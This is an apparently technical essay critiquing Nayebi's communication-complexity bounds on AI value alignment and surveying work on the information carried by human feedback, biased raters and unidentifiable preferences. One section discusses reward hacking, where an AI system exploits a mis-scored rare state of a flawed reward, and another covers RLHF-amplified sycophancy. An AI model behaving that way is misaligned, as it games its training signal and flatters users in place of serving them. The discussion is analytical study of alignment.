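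The construction fails if all the objectives depend on the same integers. Suppose that privacy, helpfulness and any number of other values are weighted averages of the two scales in the example. Harmless contents might count for 80% of the privacy score and 30% of the helpfulness score, and both agents know the weights. Once each agent has sent the first six bits of its one integer, each knows the other's integer to within half a step. Their estimates of every weighted average are then well within 0.01 of each other. The agents send 12 bits in total, regardless of the number of values.

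Some functions of the same two integers require more bits. For instance, a value might depend on whether the user's number is odd, which the first six digits do not reveal. But the agents can always send all seven digits each, 14 bits in total, and then both know the complete state and can compute any function of it. So the number of bits needed may grow with M at first, as new values depend on further digits, but it never exceeds 14.

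Nayebi's framework does not account for this saving because it gives each objective its own set of states, so it counts a fact that matters to several values as several facts. In the earlier example, whether the relative is a legal guardian might affect the scores on privacy, helpfulness and harmlessness, but an agent would need to learn it only once.

The agents' priors matter for the same reason. A reader of Nayebi's post suggested that human values might be very large and complex but almost entirely deducible from an AI system's pretraining text, given a short pointer to the right part of it. Nayebi replied that constructing the pointer already requires resolving the same ambiguity, and that the bound "applies regardless of where the bits are paid". This is correct if one counts all the information the system ever receives about the values, but Proposition 1 counts only the bits that agents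 exchange after starting from given priors. In its hard instances, the other agent's integers are uniformly distributed and independent of everything an agent knows, so no earlier reading could have helped. An AI system that has already learned much about people's values from text starts with a different prior and may need far fewer bits from its user.

The reader accepted the point about total information but answered that some bits are much easier to get than others, since 30 trillion tokens of text come to roughly 10¹⁵ bits. At five bits per value, this would be enough for 200 trillion values if the text contained the right information.

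### The factor N²

For more than two agents, Nayebi considers one pair at a time. He treats the other agents' integers as known, so the pair faces the two-agent problem and needs order log(1/ε) bits. Adding the bits for all N(N − 1)/2 pairs gives order N² log(1/ε) bits for each objective.

The addition is valid only if the bits that help one pair don't help another. But in Nayebi's framework the agents broadcast their messages, so one message can help every pair that includes the speaker. The following check, which is not in Nayebi's paper, shows how much this matters.

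Suppose 100 agents each hold an integer from 1 to 128, and each broadcasts the first six binary digits of its integer. Any two agents have heard the same digits from the other 98, so they make the same guesses about those integers, and this part of their estimates is identical. Each of the two also knows its own integer exactly and the other's to within half a step. Their estimates therefore differ by at most one step, or 1/256, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. All 4,950 pairs agree after 600 bits, whereas five bits for each pair would have come to 24,750.

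In general, this protocol uses order N log(1/ε) bits per objective. The window argument still applies to each agent separately, so each agent must send about log(1/ε) bits, and every protocol needs at least order N log(1/ε) bits. The number of bits needed for agreement on these instances therefore grows in proportion to N.

Broadcasting may be too generous an assumption, since a single bit reaches every agent at once. Suppose instead that the agents can only send private messages along the links of a tree that connects them all. Each agent rounds its own term in the score to the nearest multiple of ε/N. The agents at the ends of the branches send their rounded terms toward the root, and each agent along the way adds its own and passes on the sum. The root agent then sends the final total back to everyone. Each rounding introduces an error of at most ε/(2N), so the total is within ε/2 of the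 true score. Every agent's estimate must therefore be within ε/2 of the total, so any two estimates are within ε of each other.

With 100 agents and ε = 0.01, a running total has about 500,000 possible values and fits into 19 bits. The agents use each of the 99 links twice, so they send 3,762 bits in all. In general, they send on the order of N log(N/ε) bits, which again is far below N² log(1/ε) when N is large.

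Nayebi argues in the post that the N² factor is less of a problem in practice, because people want AI systems to agree with them and often don't care whether the systems agree with one another. Counting only the pairs that include a person would reduce N² to N, if the number of people stays fixed. But if every AI system is within ε/2 of the same person's estimate, any two systems are within ε of each other. Leaving out the pairs of AI systems therefore reduces the requirement very little. Making the systems agree with one another as well requires, at most, halving ε and δ for the remaining pairs, and halving ε adds only one bit to log₂(1/ε).

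Dividing the sum by 2ⁿ⁺¹ keeps the score between 0 and 1 for two agents, but with 100 agents the score can reach 50. Keeping it between 0 and 1 for N agents requires dividing by N·2ⁿ instead. This shrinks the scores but not the tolerance ε, so the problem gets easier as N grows.

After rescaling, each agent's integer accounts for at most 1/N of the score. Before anyone sends a message, each agent assumes that the integers it doesn't know are average, so two agents' estimates differ by less than 1/N. If ε is at least 1/N, they agree without communicating. For example, a hundred agents start within 0.01 of one another. If a failure probability of 0.05 is allowed, 78 agents are enough for the same tolerance of 0.01, because two integers are rarely at opposite ends of the range.

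Giving every pair of agents its own integers would not make the cost grow with the number of values as long as the score is a single sum. An agent with 99 integers could add them up and broadcast the leading digits of the total, since nobody needs to know the separate terms.

The sum of private integers does not require order N² log(1/ε) bits, but a different construction might, so none of this refutes Proposition 1 itself. Nayebi has kept the dependence on N in later presentations. In the abstract he posted to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity in November 2025, he names a large N, alongside a large M, as a source of unavoidable cost. In his June 2026 talk, he explained the N² in a related bound as the number of pairs of agents.

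Neither objection applies to two agents, because the scores lie in the right range and there is only one pair. The construction still gives a lower bound of order M log(1/ε) bits for a person and an AI system whose M objectives depend on independent private facts.

### One objective for every state

A number of bits of order M is linear in M, but Nayebi warns that it "can mean an exponential number of bits". This happens only if M is exponentially large in some other quantity. In his example, M = Θ(D), the number of objectives is proportional to the number of states, which the post describes as a distinct objective for each state of the world.

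The number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts needed to describe each state. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a request, such as whether it involves money or whether the recipient works for the company, distinguish 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. With one objective for each state and the tolerances used above, the user would have to send at least 4.4 billion bits, or about 550 megabytes. Each additional yes-or-no fact would double this minimum, but the number of bits per objective would stay the same.

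The proof supports these figures only if each of the billion objectives has its own independent unknowns. If they all depend on the same state, described by the same thirty facts, two agents can settle every score by sending at most 30 bits each, even though the number of possible states is large.

The user's values are a more plausible source of so many independent unknowns. Suppose the user either approves or disapproves of each of the 2³⁰ kinds of request, and no answer gives any clue to another. Describing these preferences takes one bit per kind, as in the example with ten kinds, for a total of 2³⁰ bits, or about 134 megabytes. One can count them as about a billion objectives, one for each kind of request, or as a single value with about a billion unrelated scores. The information needed is the same either way, and it comes from the lack of any pattern in the scores.

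Nayebi thinks his construction has a real counterpart, because people may agree about some states of the world and disagree about others. Reaching agreement then takes many bits only to the extent that a person's view of one state doesn't help predict their view of the next. If the user's approval depended on just three of the thirty facts, there would be 4,060 ways to choose the three and 256 possible rules for each choice, or about a million candidates in all. The user could identify the right one in 20 bits.

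## When the number of possible situations enters the bound

Nayebi's upper bound for unbounded agents grows with D, the number of possible states, but his lower bound in Proposition 1 does not. D can easily reach a billion, so there is a wide gap between the communication he proves sufficient and the amount he proves necessary. Two further propositions raise the lower bound by allowing fewer protocols, and another deals with agents that learn by sampling. In all three, the increase depends on ν, the distance between the agents' priors. These increases therefore matter mainly if agents have to remove that distance before they can agree.

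### Smooth protocols

Proposition 2 covers protocols that Nayebi calls smooth. When the agents reach agreement on the scores, their beliefs about the state must also be closer together than their priors were. He measures this by total variation distance, which for single priors is half of ν. In the earlier example, the user gives the relative a 0.9 chance of being a guardian and the assistant gives 0.6, so ν is 0.6 and the total variation distance is 0.3. If δ is 0.05, a smooth protocol has to bring the two probabilities to less than 0.25 apart. Some instances then require

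Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) bits.

Nayebi describes this as a strict improvement on Proposition 1, but the order of growth is the same when ε is 1/2 or less. The proposition assumes that ν is at most 1, and log₂(1/ε) is at least 1 for these values of ε, so the sum in brackets is at most twice log₂(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, the bracket rises from 6.6 to at most 7.6. The extra term matters much only when the tolerance is so loose that log₂(1/ε) is close to zero.

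### Messages that rule nothing out

Proposition 3 does bring in the number of states:

Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits,

where D is now the size of the smallest state set. It holds under three conditions, which concern the messages, the agents' initial knowledge and the route they take to agreement.

The messages must have bounded Bayes factors. A message's Bayes factor for two states is its probability in one state divided by its probability in the other. A Bayesian who hears the message multiplies the odds between the two states by this factor. In a BBF(β) protocol, the Bayes factor of a b-bit message lies between 1/βᵇ and βᵇ. With β = 3, a single bit can at most triple the odds or cut them to a third. Nayebi considers this a mild condition, because real agents usually change their minds gradually.

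The agents' knowledge partitions must be connected and tight. Two states are linked if some agent cannot tell them apart. The partitions are connected if the links lead from every state to every other, and tight if removing any one link would break that connection. For example, the state might be a request's risk level, from 1 to 1,024. The user can narrow it down to one of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on. The assistant can narrow it down to one of the pairs 2–3, 4–5 and so on, and recognizes the two extreme levels exactly. The links form a single line from 1 to 1,024, and removing any link splits the line in two.

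The agents must also reach agreement through the canonical equalities of Hellman and Samet, the conditions under which a single prior would account for everyone's current beliefs. The loop test in the medical-record example, which required the odds around the loop to multiply to 1, was a condition of this kind. The agents use the common prior to agree on the score only after they meet these conditions.

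Without these restrictions, the two agents could agree on any score that depends on the risk level by exchanging ten bits. The user sends nine bits to name one of 512 pairs of levels. Only one level in that pair fits the assistant's information, so the assistant now knows the level and can tell the user which of the two it is with one more bit. In general, an agent can announce its cell in at most ⌈log₂ D⌉ bits. If all N agents do so, they send order N log D bits per objective and end up with the same information. When that information identifies the state, they agree exactly, however different their priors were.

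The Bayes-factor condition excludes this announcement. A user who has narrowed the level down to 3–4 never announces 5–6, so the announcement has probability zero in some states, and no β is large enough to satisfy the condition. A BBF protocol therefore cannot include any message that rules out a state. The condition also excludes Nayebi's own protocol with "high", "medium" and "low" messages, but he shows that a noisy version of it satisfies BBF(3) with little extra communication.

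Adding noise can also make the announcement satisfy BBF(3). Suppose each agent flips every bit with probability 1/4 before sending it. Any given bit is then at most three times as likely in one state as in another, as BBF(3) requires. If the agents send each of the ten bits 79 times and go by the majority, the chance that any of the ten is wrong is below 1 in 8,000. This is enough for the tolerances used so far, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The table compares the number of bits sent with the term Dν, taking ν = 1 and leaving out the constant.

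| Risk levels (D) | Bits to announce exactly | Bits to announce with noise | Dν |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 10 | 790 | 1,024 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 20 | 1,700 | 1.05 million |
| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 30 | 2,610 | 1.07 billion |

Nayebi does not consider this protocol. It works for any pair of priors, because the same limit on errors holds in every state, and the communication it requires grows only slightly faster than log D. It does not contradict Proposition 3, which covers only protocols that first establish a common prior. But it does rule out gradual updating and the goal of agreeing on a score as sources of the factor D, which leaves the step of establishing a common prior.

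### A common prior that costs nothing

On tight partitions, even the detour appears to add nothing. In the example, level 1 can have any weight. The user's odds between levels 1 and 2 then fix the weight of level 2, the assistant's odds between levels 2 and 3 fix the weight of level 3, and so on up to 1,024. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights form a prior that accounts for both agents' beliefs. This works for any odds, as long as neither agent assigns probability zero to a level in its own cell.

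The loop test can't fail here because a line has no loops. It can't fail for any other tight and connected partition either, since a network with a loop could lose one of the loop's links and stay connected. So the agents in Proposition 3 have a common prior, in the sense of the canonical equalities, before anyone sends a message.

Their original priors may still be far apart. For instance, the user may have thought low risk levels were much more common than the assistant did. But once each agent has narrowed the level down to a pair, its opinion about the other pairs no longer affects its beliefs. Nayebi's algorithm tests only whether some prior fits the agents' current beliefs, so it would find one on its first attempt. The term Dν could still be necessary if the agents had to make their original priors match state by state, but the agreement criterion does not require this.

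Nayebi says Proposition 3 shows that his upper bound is tight, up to an added polynomial term, for "the broad and natural class" of protocols it covers. Even if the proposition is correct, it applies to only one way of reaching agreement, so it does not show that agents facing a billion possible situations need to exchange a billion bits.

They may need that many if the user's value follows no pattern, as in the previous section's example of a billion unrelated approvals. But if a user approves of every request below risk level 700, that value covers all 1,024 levels and takes about ten bits to describe.

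### Finding a rare disagreement by sampling

In Nayebi's model, agents with limited computing power cannot look up the probability that another agent gives to a particular state, so they have to discover differences between their priors by sampling from them.

According to Proposition 5, this can take order 1/ν samples. For any sampling protocol of the kind Nayebi considers, there are two agents with priors at least ν apart for whom the protocol must draw that many samples before the first message. Suppose the user believes that one request in 2,000 is of a certain dangerous kind, the assistant believes that such requests never occur, and both give all other requests the same relative proportions. Their priors differ by 0.0005 on the dangerous kind and by a total of 0.0005 on the rest, so ν is 0.001. Samples from the assistant's prior never include the dangerous kind. Samples from the user's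 prior include it once in 2,000 draws on average, and it takes about 6,000 draws to be 95% sure of seeing it.

Nayebi then makes the disputed state rarer as the number of states D grows, with ν proportional to e⁻ᴰ. The number of samples therefore grows in proportion to eᴰ, reaching about ten trillion with 30 states.

The exponential growth comes from this choice of ν. Two priors over three states can also differ by e⁻³⁰, and finding the difference would take just as long. If a thousand states are equally likely, seeing all of them takes about 7,500 random draws on average. The time needed to find a difference depends on how rare the disputed state is. A larger D makes room for rarer states, since the probabilities have to sum to 1, but it doesn't force any state to have a probability as small as e⁻ᴰ.

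The agreement criterion also doesn't require the agents to find a state this rare. Suppose the user and the assistant have the same evidence about each request. If the evidence gives no information about whether a request is dangerous, the user's concern changes its estimate of the score by at most 0.0005, because scores lie between 0 and 1. This is well within the tolerance of 0.01. If the evidence identifies every dangerous request, the agents may disagree sharply about those requests, but they occur with probability 0.0005 and the criterion allows failure with probability 0.05. The evidence might instead show only that a request belongs to a suspicious 5% that includes all the dangerous ones. The user then thinks there is a 1% chance of danger, which changes its estimate by at most 0.01, still within the tolerance.

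More generally, when two agents share their evidence, a single disputed state with probability below εδ cannot break their agreement. A state more likely than that appears within about 1/(εδ) draws on average, which is 2,000 draws for these tolerances, regardless of the number of states. Proposition 5 correctly bounds how long it takes to detect a small difference between priors. It bounds the time needed to reach agreement only if the agents need an exact common prior or set ε and δ low enough that the difference could break their agreement.

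An assistant that acts disastrously once in a million requests might satisfy the criterion and still be unacceptable. Nayebi says in an appendix that his framework can model rare events, but he leaves open whether agreeing on a particular measure of risk would take less communication than agreeing on full expectations. The choice of measure affects how rare a case can be before it stops mattering. For example, if the agents have to agree on the average score over the worst 1% of cases, those cases count 100 times as much as they would in an ordinary average.

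The scale of the scores can have a similar effect. If a disaster is a million times worse than an ordinary mistake, fitting both between 0 and 1 means an ordinary mistake lowers the score by only a millionth. An agent then needs an ε below one in a million to tell a mistake from a success, and at this tolerance a one-in-a-million disaster affects the estimates enough to matter. The smaller ε adds little communication, because log₂(1/ε) is still only about 20, but the agents now need on the order of a million random samples to see the disaster once.

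### The running time of one algorithm

Nayebi also gives an upper bound for agents with limited computing power, which have to imitate a conversation between ideal Bayesians. To choose its next message, an agent must estimate what a Bayesian would believe after the messages so far. That belief depends on what the other agent would have sent in other states, which in turn depends on the messages before that. The agents approximate these beliefs with a sampling tree. For each possible state, they draw B samples, then B more for each of those, and so on for every message in the conversation, so a tree for T messages has about Bᵀ branches.

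The agents also add a little random noise to what they send, so that small sampling errors don't change the conversation much. The proof works for noise with a triangular distribution, but Nayebi reports that uniform noise would not be enough.

Theorem 2 gives the resulting time. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, it is of order

M · τ · ( B^(N²D) + B^(9M²N⁷/(δε)²) ),

where τ is the time it takes for every agent, human or artificial, to draw one sample and evaluate one state. B has to be at least 40/ε. The first term is the cost of finding common priors and the second is the cost of agreeing once the agents have them, with δ as the failure probability allowed for that second stage. The exponents are the message counts from the unbounded algorithm, up to a constant. An estimate of messages that was merely loose for ideal agents is therefore very expensive here, because any excess ends up in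 an exponent.

Corollary 1 covers a more demanding goal. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term "Bayesian wannabes" in 2003 for agents who estimate what they would believe if they had enough computing power. Aaronson developed this into a kind of Turing test, in which a referee tries to distinguish the agents' conversation from one between real Bayesians. Nayebi extends the test to many objectives and separate priors. He calls agents "total Bayesian wannabes" if, for every yes-or-no test of the state and the conversation, the probability of a "yes" result differs by at most ρ between them and real Bayesians.

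To pass this test, the agents need a much larger B. In Nayebi's example with two agents, a common prior, one objective and ε = δ = ρ = 1/2, the algorithm's bound is about 10^(10^13.28) subroutine calls, each of which draws a sample or evaluates a state. That number has about 19 trillion digits, while the estimated number of atoms in the universe has about 80.

The example does not show how the required resources grow with the number of states, because a common prior removes the only term that contains D. The figure would be the same even with only one possible state, when both agents would know the state from the start and could each find the exact score with a single evaluation. This enormous figure is an upper bound on the resources one algorithm needs, and the paper does not prove that agents need anything close to it. Unbounded Bayesians with the same tolerances would agree within eight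 messages, by the limit of 1/(δε²).

Agents can often avoid the simulation by exchanging evidence instead of estimates. If the user says that the relative is a guardian and the assistant says that the email account is unencrypted, each can evaluate the privacy score of that state directly. They then skip the part of the algorithm that takes the most computation, which is inferring what someone must know from the number they announce. Exchanging evidence may be impractical when an agent knows a great deal or cannot put its knowledge into words, but even then there are alternatives to sampling trees. For example, the calibrated parties of Collina and colleagues reach agreement without simulating each other's reasoning.

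Aaronson drew a much more favourable conclusion from the same kind of simulation. He found that agents could do the calculations for agreement efficiently. "Efficiently" is reasonable in the complexity-theory sense, because once ε and δ are fixed, the number of subroutine calls does not grow with the amount the agents know. However, an algorithm that is efficient in this sense can still be impractical to run.

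Nayebi presents his algorithms as proof that agreement is achievable, "not as prescriptions", which fits what an upper bound can establish. But he writes that his analysis of bounded agents "quantifies exactly how much harder" practical settings are. To support that claim, he would need a lower bound of similar size that applies to every algorithm.

### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. In an abstract posted in November 2025, Nayebi writes that with large state spaces and finite samples, "reward hacking is globally inevitable", because the samples include too few examples of rare, very harmful states. In the AAAI paper, he attributes the claim to Proposition 5 and adds that, by Proposition 3, it holds even for unbounded agents who exchange finitely many bits and update smoothly.

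The point about thin coverage is right, and it doesn't depend on the propositions. If developers train a reward model on 10,000 randomly chosen requests, a kind of request that occurs once in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in the training data.

Reward hacking requires more than a missed state. The reward model must also score that state too high, and the AI system must then find the mistake and act on it. A reward model that has learned a general rule may score the missed state correctly, just as a user who has explained that medical records are private doesn't need to go through every kind of medical record. But a system can easily find and act on a mistake when developers train it to maximize a flawed reward, since training may lead it to seek out states that were rare in the original sample. Nayebi's model includes none of this. His agents exchange estimates and do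 not choose actions, and they have no learned reward that could be wrong, because they can evaluate the true objective at any state.

The propositions are also worst-case results, a weaker claim than the word "inevitable" suggests. Some values are easy to learn in any state space, such as a value that depends on a single fact shown in every request. Proposition 3 supports the claim less than Proposition 5 does, because it concerns the bits agents need to agree through a common prior, not whether any state receives the wrong score.

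Nayebi's practical advice based on the claim is easier to defend. He recommends concentrating oversight on the parts of the state space where mistakes would be most harmful, for example by choosing test cases adversarially, instead of covering everything evenly. Proposition 5 counts only unconditional samples, which the agents draw from a whole prior. An overseer who suspects that a certain kind of request is dangerous can write test cases of that kind, so the first sample is informative even if such requests hardly ever arrive by chance. The method is less useful against dangers that nobody has thought of, because the overseer has to know which requests to write.

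## How much one human judgement tells the learner

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback often collect comparisons, in which a person sees two outcomes and picks the better one. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. It carries less if the person sometimes picks the worse outcome.

Suppose the user of the office assistant picks the better outcome 75% of the time and makes mistakes at random. Let V stand for which outcome is better and Y for the user's answer. The amount that Y reveals about V is their mutual information,

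I(V; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | V).

The first term is at most one bit. The second, the conditional entropy, comes entirely from the user's mistakes:

H(Y | V) = −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81.

One such comparison therefore carries at most about 0.19 bit. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel, which here is the user's judgement. If each of a million independent values takes five bits, as in the worst-case construction, the learner needs at least five million bits, or about 26 million comparisons.

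| How often the judge is right | Bits per comparison, at most | Comparisons for five million bits, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 5 million |
| 90% | 0.53 | 9.4 million |
| 75% | 0.19 | 26 million |
| 60% | 0.029 | 172 million |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 692 million |

For judges who do little better than chance, capacity falls with the square of their margin over 50%. The figures also assume that the learner cannot predict the answers. If it is already 95% sure which outcome is better, an answer from a judge who is right 75% of the time gives it only 0.04 bit.

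A judge may be unreliable because the two outcomes are almost equally good or because the judge is hardly paying attention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models accuracy as 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in reward and β is the judge's attention. When βΔ is 1.1, the judge is right 75% of the time. If attention drops to a tenth with Δ unchanged, accuracy drops to 53%, and it takes almost 90 labels to match the capacity of one label given with the original attention. With no attention, the labels are random, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

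*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) puts human feedback at one to two bits per comparison, which is too high for a choice between two options. Two bits would require at least four possible judgements, such as "much better" and "slightly better" in each direction, and a judge who never makes mistakes.

### Fano's inequality

Capacity limits how much a learner can find out, and Fano's inequality converts that limit into a minimum rate of error. Suppose K value functions are equally likely and the learner has to name the right one after n noisy judgements. If C is the capacity of one judgement and P is the probability that the learner names the wrong function, then

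log₂ K − nC ≤ h(P) + P log₂(K − 1),

where h(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answers have probabilities P and 1 − P.

The proof compares two limits on the uncertainty that remains after the judgements, and the left side is the lower limit. The learner starts with log₂ K bits of uncertainty, and by the chain rule n judgements remove at most nC bits, even if the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. This step requires the judge's mistakes to be independent from one question to the next.

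The right side is the most it can be. Anyone who knows the learner's guess can identify the true function by first stating whether the guess is right, which takes h(P) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P, they also have to specify one of the other K − 1 functions, and this takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Since h(P) is never more than 1, the inequality implies a simpler one:

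P ≥ 1 − (nC + 1)/log₂ K.

If a user's judgements are right 75% of the time, any learner choosing among the 1,024 possible privacy functions picks the wrong one at least 52% of the time after 20 judgements and at least 18% of the time after 40. Reducing the error rate to 5% takes at least 49 judgements.

Simple methods need more judgements. The assistant could ask about each of the ten kinds of request 23 times and take the majority answer, which takes 230 judgements and gets all ten right 95% of the time. If it instead repeats each question only until one answer is five ahead of the other, it needs about 99 judgements on average and gets all ten right 96% of the time.

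Part of the gap between 49 and 99 comes from Fano's inequality. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), which applies the inequality to hallucinations, shows that it is exact when every guess is equally reliable and every wrong guess is equally likely. When the guess from repeated questions is wrong, it is usually wrong about only one kind of request. That leaves about ten likely wrong guesses, while the inequality allows for 1,023.

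The inequality also counts a guess as wrong if it contains even one mistake. A learner with only half of the 26 million comparisons will get at least one of its million values wrong at least half the time, but it might still have learned close to half of them. If a few mistakes are acceptable, the inequality makes the task look harder than it is.

Even with infinitely many candidates, a finite number of judgements can be enough if the candidates have enough pattern. The bound doesn't show this, because log₂ K is then infinite. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) measures the lack of pattern with an "alignment dimension", the largest number of response pairs on which the candidate reward functions include every possible combination of preferences. If this dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough, because there are always more pairs whose answers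 are independent of those in the sample.

### Feedback as a channel of fixed capacity

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies Fano's inequality to human feedback as a whole. In its model, people form an internal judgement based on what they want, then express that judgement as feedback the learner can observe. The feedback cannot carry more information than the stage with the lower capacity allows, and Cao expects that to be forming the judgement more often than expressing it.

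The theorem concerns K possible targets, each with an action that suits it, where acting on the wrong target costs at least L. If the feedback has capacity C in bits, the expected loss of any learner is at least

L · (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ K).

Cao uses M for the number of candidate targets, which is K in this formula. Here, M is the number of values. If the values are independent and each has k candidates, log₂ K equals M log₂ k. The capacity needed for a given loss then grows in proportion to the number of values, as in Nayebi's lower bound.

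The learner in Cao's theorem sees one signal about one freshly drawn target. The formula does not contain the number of labels, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot bring the loss below the bound. But if a user's values stay the same over n judgements, the total capacity is up to nC. In the privacy example, the bound then falls to zero by the 48th judgement. The limit would stay fixed if the user's values changed before every judgement, or if all the feedback together had a fixed capacity.

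The theorem also assumes that every action suits only one target and has a loss of at least L under all the others. An assistant that asks before sending a medical record may violate this assumption, because asking may slightly annoy every user but seriously harm none. The bound is also weaker when L is small. In one of Cao's examples, the targets are rankings and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Ten items can be ranked in 3.6 million ways, but the most similar rankings differ on only one of the 45 pairs. If all the rankings are candidates, L is 1/45, so the bound can't exceed about 0.022.

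Cao pairs this lower bound with an upper bound that depends on the same capacity. With many labels, the upper bound exceeds the loss on the training data by about √(C/2), where C is now in natural units (1.44 bits each). A higher capacity therefore lowers the lower bound but raises the upper one. Above about 2.9 bits per label, the upper bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so it no longer limits the loss.

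### Representing a whole population

In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, a position paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) claim a much steeper growth rate. They argue that a system trained this way cannot be representative of diverse values, computationally tractable and robust all at once, which they call the alignment trilemma. According to their abstract, achieving representativeness and robustness for a global population takes Ω(2ᵈ) operations, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. They call this result proven, but they state the trilemma only informally and later describe their arguments as "complexity sketches".

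The definitions Sahoo and colleagues use don't on their own make the required number of samples grow exponentially. They count a policy as representative if its estimated score is within ε of the average score the population would give it. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, shows that 38,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate that average to within 0.01 with probability 99.9%, whatever the size of the population. Sahoo and colleagues put the requirement at 10 million to 100 million samples.

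The average also captures very little of the diversity in people's judgements. If half the population rates a policy 1 and the other half rates it 0, an estimate of 0.5 is perfectly representative, although the policy fails half the population. Estimating the average separately for each of M groups would address this, but it would require about 38,000 people per group. If all the estimates have to be right at once, the total number of people grows slightly faster than M.

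The paper's definition of robustness requires acceptable average value under all but a fraction δ of randomly drawn disturbances. If a policy passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand. Finding such a policy may be much harder than checking it, and the paper notes that searching for the worst disturbance is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known. The factor 2ᵈ comes from a stronger requirement. It arises if a system has to handle every one of the 2ᵈ contexts and nothing it learns about one helps with another, as with the billion unrelated approvals described earlier.

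Sahoo and colleagues also point out that developers tend to choose annotators with similar backgrounds because their labels agree more often. This problem doesn't depend on the exponential bound, and collecting more labels from the same group would not solve it.

### Mistakes that do not average out

The calculations with a 75% judge assume that mistakes are random, so repeating a question eventually reveals the answer. If mistakes favour one side, repetition makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose raters prefer a flattering response to a true one 60% of the time. A learner that goes with the majority picks the flattering response 60% of the time after one rating and about 98% after 101. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that raters might lean this way because a response that agrees with the user may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share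 the user's belief.

Some answers may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place responses on a spectrum from no signal to full signal. In two datasets, they found that inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In the *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) experiments, annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. Reward models trained on these labels showed no visible change on standard metrics, so developers could easily miss the problem.

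Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate the cost of systematic mistakes. His model has two possible worlds, whose rewards differ only in a rare kind of context with frequency α. In these contexts, labels favour the truly better action with probability 1/2 + b in one world and 1/2 − b in the other. Labels elsewhere are coin tosses. If acting on the wrong world costs γ, then with n queries the expected loss in the less favourable world is at least

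(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4b · artanh(2b).

With α = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the bound is 11% of γ after 1,000 queries and less than 0.01% after 10,000. It shrinks exponentially, so it does not justify the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

Gaikwad adds that a learner can overcome the bias if an oracle flags the affected contexts. He calculates that a majority vote over 231 labels from those contexts would reduce the expected loss below 1% of γ. The learner would have to go through about 23,000 contexts to find that many.

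However, if there are only two actions, the oracle does not help in the model as Gaikwad defines it. Suppose sending a record is better in one world, and labels favour the better action 60% of the time. In the other world, not sending is better, but labels favour the better action only 40% of the time. In both worlds, 60% of the labels favour sending, so no number of labels can distinguish the worlds, and the majority vote is the same in both. The lower bound is still true, but the actual loss never shrinks. Both of his theorems would work as intended if labels favoured the better action 60% of the time in both worlds.

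### When behaviour fits opposite values

Learners can also observe what people do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses Fano's inequality to show that people who reliably get what they want also reveal what they want. Suppose a person has one of 1,024 equally likely goals, no two of which can be achieved together, and succeeds 95% of the time. An observer who names the goal that the person achieved is right 95% of the time, so the observed events must carry at least 9.2 of the ten bits needed to identify the goal. But the observer has to know that the person is competent.

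*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The observer has to work out p and R from the person's entire policy, including how they would act in situations that never arise. More observations therefore cannot help.

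Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. This holds because, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and always outputs the observed policy. For example, a user who never lets the assistant send medical records may value privacy and act on it, may want the records sent but consistently choose the worst option, or may want nothing and act purely out of habit.

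Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R). Any program for a compatible pair can also compute the policy. A few more instructions turn that policy into the "pure habit" explanation, or into one where the person is rewarded for each action simply because they take it, so these explanations are always close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so the explanation that a person pursues R well and the explanation that they pursue −R as badly as possible have programs of nearly the same length.

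The paper argues that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is much longer than a wrong one that predicts the same behaviour, because it has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It supports this claim with examples but does not prove it. If the claim is right, a simplicity prior strongly favours the wrong explanation. Each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, so one that is 100 bits longer starts with odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against it. Evidence never changes these odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

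The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program, but they would already need to know which explanation was sensible.

### Assumptions that make values learnable again

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that values can be learned. People routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient, but they do not prove that any particular set is.

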